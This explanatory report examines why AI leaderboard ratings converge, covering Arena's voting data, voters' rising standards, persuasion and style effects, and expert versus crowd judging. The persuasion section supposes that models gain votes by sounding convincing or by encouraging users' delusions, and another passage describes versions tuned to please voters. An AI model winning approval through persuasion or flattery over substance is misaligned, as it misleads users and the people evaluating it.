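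Gaps between models don't necessarily widen when prompts cover a specialist subject. On Arena's board for software and IT prompts, which draws on about 3.1 million votes, the top 15 models span only 22 points, compared with 34 on all prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the small model Granite 4.1 8B by 197 points on that board and by 222 on all prompts. On coding prompts, however, Claude Opus 4.7 led Google's Gemma 4 31B by 65 points in May (Arena, 2026), compared with 49 points on all prompts in November. The results may differ because of how hard the prompts are, since many questions about software don't involve writing a difficult program.

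Even where the gaps widen, it's hard to tell why. The person who writes an expert prompt also votes on the answers, so the tasks and the judges change together. Arena identifies expert prompts by their depth of reasoning and specificity, so a student who pastes in a difficult exam question may count as an expert, whether or not they can judge the answers. Harder tasks could therefore widen the gaps even if the judges are no better.

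### The straight line and what happened to it

Before mid-2025, the ratings of leading models rose linearly with both release date and the logarithm of training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). The two trends go together because developers increased compute exponentially.

A straight line against the logarithm of compute means that each doubling of compute added the same number of points. This resembles Fechner's law, in which each doubling of a weight adds the same amount of felt heaviness. But arena judges don't see the compute used to train a model, only its answers. Each doubling might improve the answers by the same amount, in which case the logarithm would describe how training works rather than how people judge.

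For release dates, the line was:

rating = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

The best models should therefore gain about 159 points a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or 2025.6, so its predicted rating was 1,406. Its actual rating at the time was 1,442 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its prediction by more, with a rating of 1,455 against a predicted 1,384.

These models may have beaten the line because they could reason. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also rose faster once reasoning models arrived. But on general prompts, reasoning before answering hardly affects the votes. In November 2026, the reasoning version of Opus 4.5 was 4 points ahead of the ordinary one, and the gap was 7 points for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This comparison could understate the effect, since training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without reasoning.

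A change in Arena's scale is a more likely explanation. The table compares the line with ratings from November 2026 and includes scores from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Epoch's index | Rating predicted by the line | Arena rating, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 1,024 | 1,288 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 1,210 | 1,346 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 1,305 | 1,402 |
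| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 1,336 | 1,445 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 1,357 | 1,432 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 1,406 | 1,435 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 1,461 | 1,437 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 156 | 1,486 | 1,503 |

The line doesn't fit Arena's current ratings, where GPT-4 is 264 points above it and GPT-5 is only 29 points above it. GPT-4 isn't a reasoning model and was released long before 2025, so no special feature of the 2025 models can explain most of the difference. Arena has changed its methods several times, for example by discarding votes from people with suspicious voting patterns, and each change can alter old ratings as well as new ones.

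The trend is different on the current board, where the best rating rose by about 80 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 50 points a year from GPT-4.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon. If the old trend had continued, the best model of late October 2026 would have had about 1,600 points, but Carbon has 1,527. Arena's ratings slowed down while Epoch's index sped up, so the ratings have flattened relative to the index. Compression would produce this pattern, but so would a task ceiling.

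The individual models don't fully fit either explanation. GPT-5.2 is 15 points above GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index but 8 points below it on Arena. Opus 4.6 is only 2 to 3 points above GPT-5.2 on the index but 66 points above it on Arena. If voters only saw later gains as smaller, a model with a higher index score would not score lower on Arena, and a small gain near the top of the index would not bring such a large jump. Voters must also be rewarding something that Epoch's benchmarks mostly don't measure, such as clear writing or a pleasant manner. Pretraining loss is consistent with the votes for GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o1 and o3 did.

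### Style, mood and persuasion

Arena adjusts for style to remove some of these influences, but the right adjustment depends on the task. Arena found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, so in August 2025 it stopped adjusting for style by default on its search leaderboard while it investigated. It also introduced an adjustment for sentiment because newer models seemed to express more emotion than older ones.

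Even a mild preference for a friendly tone could change the ranking of the top models. If the friendlier of two otherwise equally good answers wins 55% of votes, its tone is worth 35 points. If the leading model were always friendlier than its opponents, correcting for tone would lower its score by about that much, enough to drop it from first place to about sixteenth.

Length may matter more. The 67% win rate that Scale AI found for much longer answers corresponds to a lead of 123 points, which is more than the gap between the first- and hundredth-ranked models on Arena.

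Persuasion is harder to remove. Voters who can't check an answer may choose the one that sounds more convincing, and developers who train models on human preferences then reward the models for sounding convincing. If this hypothesis is right, the 2025 models beat the line because they had become more persuasive as well as more capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 were both well above the line and did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a model encourages a user's delusions.

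Two models are not much evidence, especially since the other leading models of the time also scored above the line. GPT-4's larger surplus on the current board weakens the case further. But the hypothesis matters for compression even if it doesn't explain 2025. If models keep getting more persuasive, their ratings could keep rising after voters have stopped noticing improvements in substance, which would hide the flattening that compression causes.

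Votes can also depend on the conversation that came before. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured answers from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It now corrects for both biases. These chats have harder and longer prompts than usual, and Arena counts only votes that pick a winner. Both features should widen the gaps between models, yet the leaders remain close together.

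### Private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena before deciding which one to publish. In 2025, critics argued that this inflates ratings, because a company can enter many versions and reveal only the best result. They illustrated this with a simulation in which the inflation exceeded 100 points.

Suppose a company enters 50 equally good versions of a model and each takes part in 3,000 votes. Judging by the margins of error on Arena's board, luck alone would make their ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of the 50 ratings would then be about 13 points too high on average. Arena gave a similar figure in its reply to the critics, about 11 points for the same numbers of tests and votes, and objected that their simulation had used an arbitrary amount of variation.

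The lucky version has no advantage in later votes, so an 11-point error would shrink to about 1 point after another 27,000 votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled a privately tested model's rating "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes. An 11-point error is very small compared with the gap between a new model and one from 2023, but it exceeds the 7 points that separated first place from second on 22 November.

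However, this calculation assumes that the versions are equally good. If voters prefer some versions to others, a company that publishes the favourite keeps its advantage however many votes come in. Arena considers this good, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that voters like most may not be the most capable. For example, Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview quoted by Willison that Meta had not tuned the released version of Llama 4 for Arena, so it ranked lower.

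If every company tunes its models this way to please the same voters, the leading models' ratings could also converge even though their abilities on difficult work still differ widely.

### When a scoring rule hides an advantage

In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses both preference votes and signs of success or trouble during real sessions, such as whether people download the files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. Two of its measures initially underrated the best models.

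One of them, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake. Arena noted that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections and that the score had missed this advantage. In September, it began to count every turn it could judge, including those that needed no correction.

The other measure counted how many turns a model took to recover from a failed command. It ignored sessions in which no command failed, so it too gave no credit for flawless work. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models' positions shifted. Both old rules scored a model only after it had made a mistake, so they hid real differences between models regardless of how people perceived them.

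## How judges' standards rise when the models stay the same

Users often complain that a popular AI model has got worse some time after its release. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. In a forum post titled *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one user had no proof of a decline but felt that GPT-5 was no longer the model OpenAI had launched. Such users may be right, because companies sometimes change a model without renaming it. But the users' own standards may also have risen, an effect called reference drift. Arena's early votes offer a way to distinguish between these explanations, because many of the models on the site never changed.

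### Comparing verdicts on the same pair

Chen and colleagues used the public log of Arena votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. They excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing product, such as Google's Bard. That left 106 frozen models, 33 of them dated versions such as gpt-4-0613 and 73 with published weights. Voters had compared these models with each other 1,260,967 times, in 2,231 pairs, without knowing which models they were judging.

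In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, a voter presses "both are bad" when neither answer meets their standard. A voter who requires a score of 5 out of 10 and gives two answers a 6 and a 7 picks the 7. The voter would reject both if their standard rose to 8, or if they read more closely and found mistakes that lowered the scores to 3 and 4. The researchers call the voter pickier in either case.

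Across the whole site, the share of rejected answers also depends on which models are available that month. To remove this influence, the researchers fitted a formula with a separate starting level for each pair:

chance of "both are bad" = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The level accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change. Those changes could come from the voters, their prompts, or the way the models and the website ran.

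Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period, and the pair behind a typical vote was there for only about two months. The trend therefore comes from many overlapping pairs rather than one group that voters judged throughout.

### More rejections, but the same preferences

The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. From January to August 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. By August 2024, the share for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

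The raw vote shares also show the increase. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%. The pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, as well as small open models.

Some of the rise was sudden. Rejections jumped by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by almost 9 points on 7 August, when daily traffic grew from about 5,800 votes to 7,500. Slowly rising standards can't easily explain such a large jump in one day, and the extra traffic may have brought in different voters. Without that final week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

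The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this rate showed no clear trend. Over those seven months, it changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction (95% interval), while rejections rose by about 14 points.

Higher standards could have changed how often the stronger model won. Suppose model A's answers to three prompts are worth 9, 7 and 4, and model B's are worth 6, 5 and 5. A voter who accepts any answer worth at least 3 prefers A on two prompts out of three. A voter who requires at least 6 rejects both answers to the last prompt, so A wins both remaining votes. In other examples, the stronger model would win a smaller share of the remaining votes. The steady 66.5% is therefore a finding about Arena's voters and doesn't follow from the model of a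 vote.

In 2023, the stronger model's share was less steady. It fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Voters becoming worse at telling answers apart would produce this pattern, but those months had few votes, covering a small set of models. The evidence that preferences stayed the same is therefore good only for 2024.

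### Did the voters change, or did different people vote?

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the people rating it change. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. Similarly, Arena could have started with enthusiasts and attracted sceptics later.

The rise also appears when each voter is compared with their own earlier votes. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. Chen and colleagues found a rise of 2.30 points a month when they used only cases in which the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may be a whole household or office.

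Newcomers became harsher too. Each month, newcomers' first recorded votes became 1.25 points more likely to reject a given pair. They couldn't have learned higher standards from voting on Arena, unless they had voted before from another address. They may have got used to better AI elsewhere, though later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people.

The researchers also checked whether seeing a strong model made a voter harsher on the next vote. Arena chooses which models a voter sees, so the comparison resembles an experiment. They found no such effect. Among votes by the same person, the rejection rate was 0.25 points lower when the previous model was rated 100 points higher.

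This differs from the laboratory experiments in which the last tone affected how listeners identified the next one. It fits Helson's adaptation level better, since a standard based on months of experience would barely move after one more answer. But a highly rated model doesn't always give a better answer, especially on an easy prompt, so some voters who had just used a strong model may not have seen an impressive answer.

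### Prompts, servers and website changes

The rate at which voters rejected answers still rose by 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for changes in the questions, which might have become harder. They adjusted for language, whether the prompt involved code or mathematics, and labels such as whether it required problem-solving or specialist knowledge. LMSYS had used an AI model to assign these labels to every prompt by the same criteria. The rise was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, and the trend appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

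The log doesn't contain the prompts, so they may have become harder in ways the labels miss. The researchers estimated how much this could matter. The prompt features they measured explained about 2% of the variation in votes on a pair. If a complete description would explain 10%, and the missing features were as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones, the rise would shrink to about 1 point a month. It would disappear only if a complete description explained 23%, which is possible but seems unlikely because individual votes are hard to predict.

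A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its instructions or its limit on answer length. The researchers checked for such changes by tracking the length of each model's answers, and only 8 of 40 models passed their test for stable length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month although its weights were fixed, while Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2%. Something besides the weights must have changed, perhaps the settings or the kinds of prompts.

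Relative to the average share of rejections, the rise for pairs of models with stable answer length is about the same as for all pairs. The rise in points was smaller, at 1.16 a month, but voters rejected those pairs less often in the first place, so the difference may not mean that changing settings caused some of the overall rise.

| Votes included | Average share of rejections | Monthly rise, in points | Monthly rise relative to the average |
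|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10% |
| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 14.7% | 1.30 | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11% |
| Models with published weights | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 10% |
| Weakest third of pairs | 20.4% | 1.63 | 8% |
| Strongest third of pairs | 14.5% | 1.75 | 12% |

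The rise continued between changes to Arena's voting page, which it should not have done if redesigns had caused it. The page's code changed 56 times during the period. The trend was 2.61 points a month between the eleven largest changes and 1.03 points a month between all 56. It was positive in all 28 of the main checks and statistically significant in 27.

Voters therefore probably became pickier, but the reason is less certain. The log can't show whether they demanded more or read more carefully, and it doesn't record which other AI systems they had used. The average strength of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the votes equally well.

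Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people would use strong AI and others weak AI for similar tasks, and then everyone would rate the same saved answers. If some of those answers had known flaws, researchers could see whether people had become better at spotting mistakes or simply stricter. The experiment would also show whether the change extends beyond Arena's voters, who are interested enough in AI to compare models for free. Nobody has published a similar analysis of votes since August 2024, so standards may have kept rising at the same pace or levelled off.

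### How rising standards differ from compression

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's votes rose by about 245 Elo points, from 823 to 1,067. A typical model from the end of this period would score about 78% against one from the beginning. Yet voters chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time at the beginning and 20.6% at the end.

The effects of better models and higher standards on the rejection rate must have roughly cancelled out. Rejections of unchanged pairs rose by 17.8 points, while rejections across the site rose by only 1.2. Better models therefore seem to have lowered rejections by about 17 points. If voters had kept their May 2023 standards, they might have rejected only about 3% of pairs in August 2024. This is a rough estimate, partly because the August figure includes the sudden jump in the last week.

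Approval barely rose with capability over this period because judges' standards rose at the same time. Extreme compression would also keep approval almost flat, but people would then perceive only a small improvement when they saw an old and a new answer side by side. Arena's voters, who saw two answers together, still chose the stronger model as often as before.

If people had changed only by raising their standards, they would still approve of newer models much more often than older ones when rating both in the same week. Arena's log suggests that they would, since voters rejected the weakest third of pairs 20.4% of the time and the strongest third 14.5% of the time.

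Arena's votes could still be compressed. If voters had always perceived the gap between two models as half its real size, the stronger model's share of votes would also have stayed the same.

The two effects are easy to confuse. The Polish newspaper article *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reported that people had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite for 2024.

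Rising standards also draw Elo ratings closer together, because "both are bad" votes counted as half a win for each model. In 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about 14 percentage points. If the stronger of two models won 66.5% of such votes, a drop in their share from 70% to 56% would shrink its lead from 82 Elo points to 65.

### When users are right that a product got worse

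Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained in March and April 2026 that it had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

The users were right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three mistakes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much the models reasoned by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it told the models to write shorter answers, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% in later testing.

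Anthropic had degraded the software around the models, but not the models themselves. A user who asked whether the model had changed would have got a reassuring but misleading answer. Anthropic was slow to find the problems because the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

An earlier wave of complaints about Claude also had technical causes. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs, one of which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour.

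OpenAI's investigation of its coding tool, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find small ones, such as a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun to connect Codex to more tools, and more of their sessions grew so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate. Users may therefore have received worse results without any change in the model or in their standards.

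The speed of a decline can help identify its cause. A rise of 1.71 points a month means about one extra rejection in every 58 votes, too few for one person to notice within a few weeks. When many people complain within days of an update, a fault in the product is therefore more likely than rising standards. A slow loss of enthusiasm over a year could come from either.

### Marketplaces have the opposite problem

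On websites where customers rate sellers, standards tend to fall instead. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. In the one marketplace where the researchers had detailed transaction data, much of the increase came from customers who gave higher ratings without being more satisfied.

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports that the average rating on one freelancing website rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years. On Uber, a driver with an average of 4.6 out of 5 risked losing access to the app. Customers had come to give five stars for any acceptable experience and lower ratings for different degrees of failure. Because the scale has no room above "acceptable", good and excellent sellers get the same rating even if customers can easily tell them apart.

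Arena's voters have less reason to be generous than clients who rate freelancers. A freelancer may lose work because of a bad rating, and clients may feel social pressure or fear retaliation. A voter on Arena doesn't know which model wrote an answer, and a harsh vote hurts no one. AI models also improved very quickly, so voters had more cause to raise their standards. This explanation is plausible, but neither group of researchers compared marketplaces with Arena directly.

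In an experiment on the freelancing website, Garg and Johari tested rating scales with more specific wording. Clients gave 80.6% of freelancers the top star rating, but they chose the highest phrase, such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", for fewer than 35.8%. The phrases were more informative, since clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire someone after choosing the highest phrase than after giving the top star rating. Ratings on the new scale didn't inflate during the test.

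Such wording could cause the opposite problem with AI. A rating of "best I've used" becomes harder to get each time a better model comes out, so ratings of an unchanged model would fall even faster than they do now.

### Correcting for the drift with frozen models

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, the drift on some models can be used to correct the ratings of others, which is called *re-anchoring*. Suppose rejections of a model rise from 15% to 22% over a few months, while rejections of frozen pairs that don't include it rise by 6 points. Then only 1 point of the 7-point increase is specific to that model.

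Chen and colleagues tested whether judges' standards rise, using eighteen frozen models with plenty of votes. Without a correction, seventeen of them seemed to get significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the model's trend. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models still seemed to be getting significantly worse, and one seemed to be getting better.

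The test shows that most of the drift was common to all the models, but it doesn't show that the voters caused it. If everyone's prompts had become harder, all the models would have done worse together, and the correction would have worked just as well. The cause hardly matters to a website that wants to know whether one product has declined, since harder prompts don't mean the product has got worse.

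Saving the prompts and answers as well would be stricter, because then only the judges could change. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) did something similar with speech in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, where they asked listeners to rate recordings from many past competitions. Within each competition, the new ratings of the systems correlated strongly with the original ones. This suggests that relative judgments last for years, but it doesn't show whether listeners had become harsher, because the correlation would be just as strong if every score had dropped by the same amount.

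Chen and colleagues recommend publishing re-anchored scores alongside the original ones, because if people now use AI for more demanding work, a model that satisfied them in 2023 is less useful to them today. They also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether it is acceptable, instead of combining the two questions in one set of buttons.

AI judges need fixed references too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared versions of the AI models that people use to mark essays. Severity shifted in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes repeatedly giving an AI judge the same set of items, which people have marked once in advance, mixed in with new work. If the judge starts to score the old items differently, the judge has changed. If its scores fall only on the new work, the system it is judging has probably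 got worse.

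## Experts, laypeople and AI judges scoring the same work

Researchers can also show the same saved answers to different kinds of judges. If only the experts can tell two answers apart, the cause is the other judges' limited ability to see the difference, or a difference in taste, rather than a task ceiling. Arena's expert prompts couldn't show this because the tasks changed too. Translation researchers needed such a test years before chatbots became popular, when some raters stopped seeing a gap between machine and professional translations.

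### Whole documents instead of sentences

In 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowdworkers had rated single sentences, and their ratings of human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators with about 14 years of experience on average. Four translators saw the Chinese text with the machine and human translations and chose the one that expressed its meaning better. On single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. If ties count as half a win, the machine led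 by 28 Elo points on single sentences, and the human led by 53 on whole articles.

In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Nobody can notice this inconsistency from one sentence, so the translators needed to see more of the work as well as have expertise. Someone who checks one function in a long program written by AI is in a similar position.

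Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested how judges' expertise affects their rankings of translations. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked the same three translations of 299 sentences. The translations came from a professional, Microsoft's system and the 2017 version of Google Translate, which was much worse. A method similar to Elo converted the rankings into scores.

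The professional translators placed the human translation 1.05 units above Microsoft's, and Microsoft's 4.66 units above Google's. For the researchers, the gaps were 0.38 and 3.21 units. The researchers' gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was almost two thirds smaller than the translators', while their gap between Microsoft's and Google's was less than a third smaller.

Compression would produce this pattern, while inconsistent or careless judging would not. But five judges is a very small sample, and the upper gap is the only one between a human and a machine, so the researchers may have disliked something about human translations rather than been worse at seeing differences near the top.

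### Crowd ratings and marked errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison. Crowdworkers and professional translators used the same 0 to 6 scale to rate ten German translations of a set of English news articles and ten English translations of a set of Chinese ones. People had written two or three of the translations in each group of ten.

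Other professionals marked up to five errors in each passage. A major error counted for 5 points, most minor errors for 1, and a passage too garbled to mark for 25. The table shows the gaps between translations on each measure. Error points determined which translations were best and worst.

| Translations compared | Gap in crowd ratings | Gap in professional ratings | Gap in error points |
|---|---|---|---|
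| English to German, best human and best machine | 0.20 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| English to German, best and worst machine | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Chinese to English, best human and best machine | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| Chinese to English, best and worst machine | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

In both languages, the gap between the best human and the best machine was about a sixth as large in the crowd's scores as in the professionals'. The crowd's gap between the best and worst machines was two fifths as large as the professionals' in German, and larger than theirs in English. So the crowd was again least sensitive to differences at the top of the quality range.

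The crowd erred mostly by overrating machine translations. It gave the worst German machine translation 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. The two groups nearly agreed about the best human translation, at 5.31 and 5.16.

Raters also differed in taste, and compression alone can't explain why their rankings sometimes reversed. Linguists produced one of the German translations by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals rated it above every machine translation, but crowdworkers ranked it fifth. It came last in the official ratings of that year's translation competition, which were done by a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

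The official Chinese–English ratings were even worse. Crowdworkers compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, and ranked the human translation last of nine. Their ranking correlated negatively with the ranking based on marked errors.

The professionals' own ratings show no compression relative to error points, unlike category ratings of loudness, which flatten in the laboratory. In German, each extra error point lowered the rating by 0.95 points between the best human and the best machine, but by only 0.65 between the best and worst machines, so the ratings stretched the gap at the top. From Chinese into English, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.17 points. The result depends on how many points each error is given, and Freitag and colleagues chose the number for a major error partly so that the scores would separate the systems well.

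### Crowd scores that don't track quality

Crowdworkers can also miss the differences between systems entirely. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems, each summarising the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between average expert and crowd scores ranged from 0.006 to 0.072 for the four qualities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

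Compression does not explain this result. If the crowd's scores had followed the logarithm of the experts' scores, the correlation would have been about 0.97, because the logarithm preserves the order.

Which system produced a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. It explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than expected by chance, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the systems equally good. Which article was summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

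Narayanan tested several explanations:

- **Random scoring.** Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they agreed about something.
- **A general impression.** Crowdworkers might have judged each summary as a whole and given it similar scores for all four qualities. But their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.068 with the experts' overall scores.
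- **Length.** The correlation between crowd scores and the length of the summary was never above 0.09.
- **A weak AI judge.** Narayanan also had AI models score the summaries. A model 64 times larger than the smallest agreed much better with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.13, but it still hardly agreed with the crowd. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest model did.

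The cause is unknown, and Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowdworkers were less skilled. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's scores the second time, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers rated only once and reached 0.49, higher than the experts' first round, so checking their agreement alone would not have revealed a problem.

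### When laypeople judge chatbots

Crowdworkers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. Something similar may happen with chatbot advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated four chatbots' answers about abuse involving technology. They noticed that one chatbot's answers were harder to follow, and those answers gave them less confidence. But their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had called perfect and those experts had called imperfect.

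Arena's voters have done better. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge some of the pairs of answers that voters had judged. The voters agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

*VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar result for conversations about images. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts on 72% of pairs, and experts agreed with each other on 77%. The two groups' model rankings had a correlation of 0.87.

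These results are reassuring about ordinary conversations, but less so about the strongest models. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with two much weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to see. The experts in *VisionArena* were doctoral students, who, like ordinary voters, might miss specialist errors such as a bad clause in a lease. Voters could be nearly as good as experts at judging large gaps and still miss most of a small gap between two very good answers, as the translation studies suggest.

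### Ratings and checklists in EuroExec

The scoring method may affect how large the gaps between AI models look, even when the judges are experts. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions based on real cases, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Two experts graded each answer from six AI models without knowing which model had written it. They rated five qualities, such as reasoning and communication, from 1 to 5. They also checked each answer against 5 to 10 requirements that the question's author had written in advance, and ranked the answers.

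| Model | Average rating | Share of checklist met | Rating gain over the model above, per 10 points of checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 37.8% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 42.9% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 47.5% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 51.5% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 58.4% | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 61.9% | 0.66 |

The ratings separated the models about as well as the checklist did. The six models' scores spanned 28% of the rating scale and 24% of the checklist scale, and the models ranked in the same order on both. The difference in ratings between each model and the next was far too large to be due to chance.

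Ratings rise a little more slowly as checklist scores increase. Ten extra checklist points brought 0.73 rating points at the bottom of the table, but only 0.35 by the level of Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 seem to break the pattern, but GPT-5.5 wrote extremely long answers, which probably lowered its communication ratings. If GPT-5.5 is excluded, Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was also 0.35 rating points per ten checklist points. The flattening could be mild compression, or weaker models may lose rating points for faults that the checklist doesn't cover.

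The flattening is much stronger when human answers are included. For 33 of the questions, the authors wrote ideal answers, which other experts graded blind along with the models' answers. The human answers met 94.9% of the checklist and received an average rating of 4.33. On the same questions, Fable 5 met 54.8% and averaged 4.04, while Mistral Large met 36.9% and averaged 3.05. Ratings therefore rose by 0.55 for every ten percentage points of the checklist between Mistral Large and Fable 5, but by only 0.07 between Fable 5 and the humans.

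Part of the reason is that the scale stops at 5. At the earlier rate, the human answers would have been rated 6.3. But their actual average was well below 5, so the limit probably doesn't explain everything.

The checklist may also exaggerate the human lead. The people who wrote the human answers had written the checklists, so they knew what to include. They had also revised their questions and checklists, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the requirements. This favours requirements that AI models tend to leave out. The checklist gap of 40 points between Fable 5 and the humans could therefore be too large, rather than the ratings gap of 0.29 being too small.

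The graders noticed that the human answers were better, ranking those answers first 74% of the time and Fable 5's first only 9% of the time. But rankings don't show how large the difference seemed to the graders.

Ratings also varied more between graders than checklist scores did. One grader gave a model's answer about the grocery chain an average rating of 4.2, and the other gave it 1.8. Yet on the checklist, the first grader found that it met 2 of the 8 requirements, and the second found that it met 1.5. Across all the questions, the correlation between two graders was 0.29 for ratings and 0.52 for the checklist.

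*EuroExec* therefore shows that ratings and a checklist can measure the same gap very differently, but it can't show that the ratings are compressed. A fairer test would use checklists written by people who wrote none of the answers, and it wouldn't select requirements because AI models fail them.

### AI judges spread the scores further

Arnal and colleagues also had an AI model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the same answers. Its ratings ran from 2.72 for Mistral Large to 4.54 for Fable 5, a gap of 1.82 points compared with the experts' 1.10. On the checklist, the gap was 34 points for the AI judge and 24 for the experts. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the AI judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. The experts may instead have avoided the ends of the scale, as listeners do in some speech tests. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the AI judge or the experts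 were more accurate.

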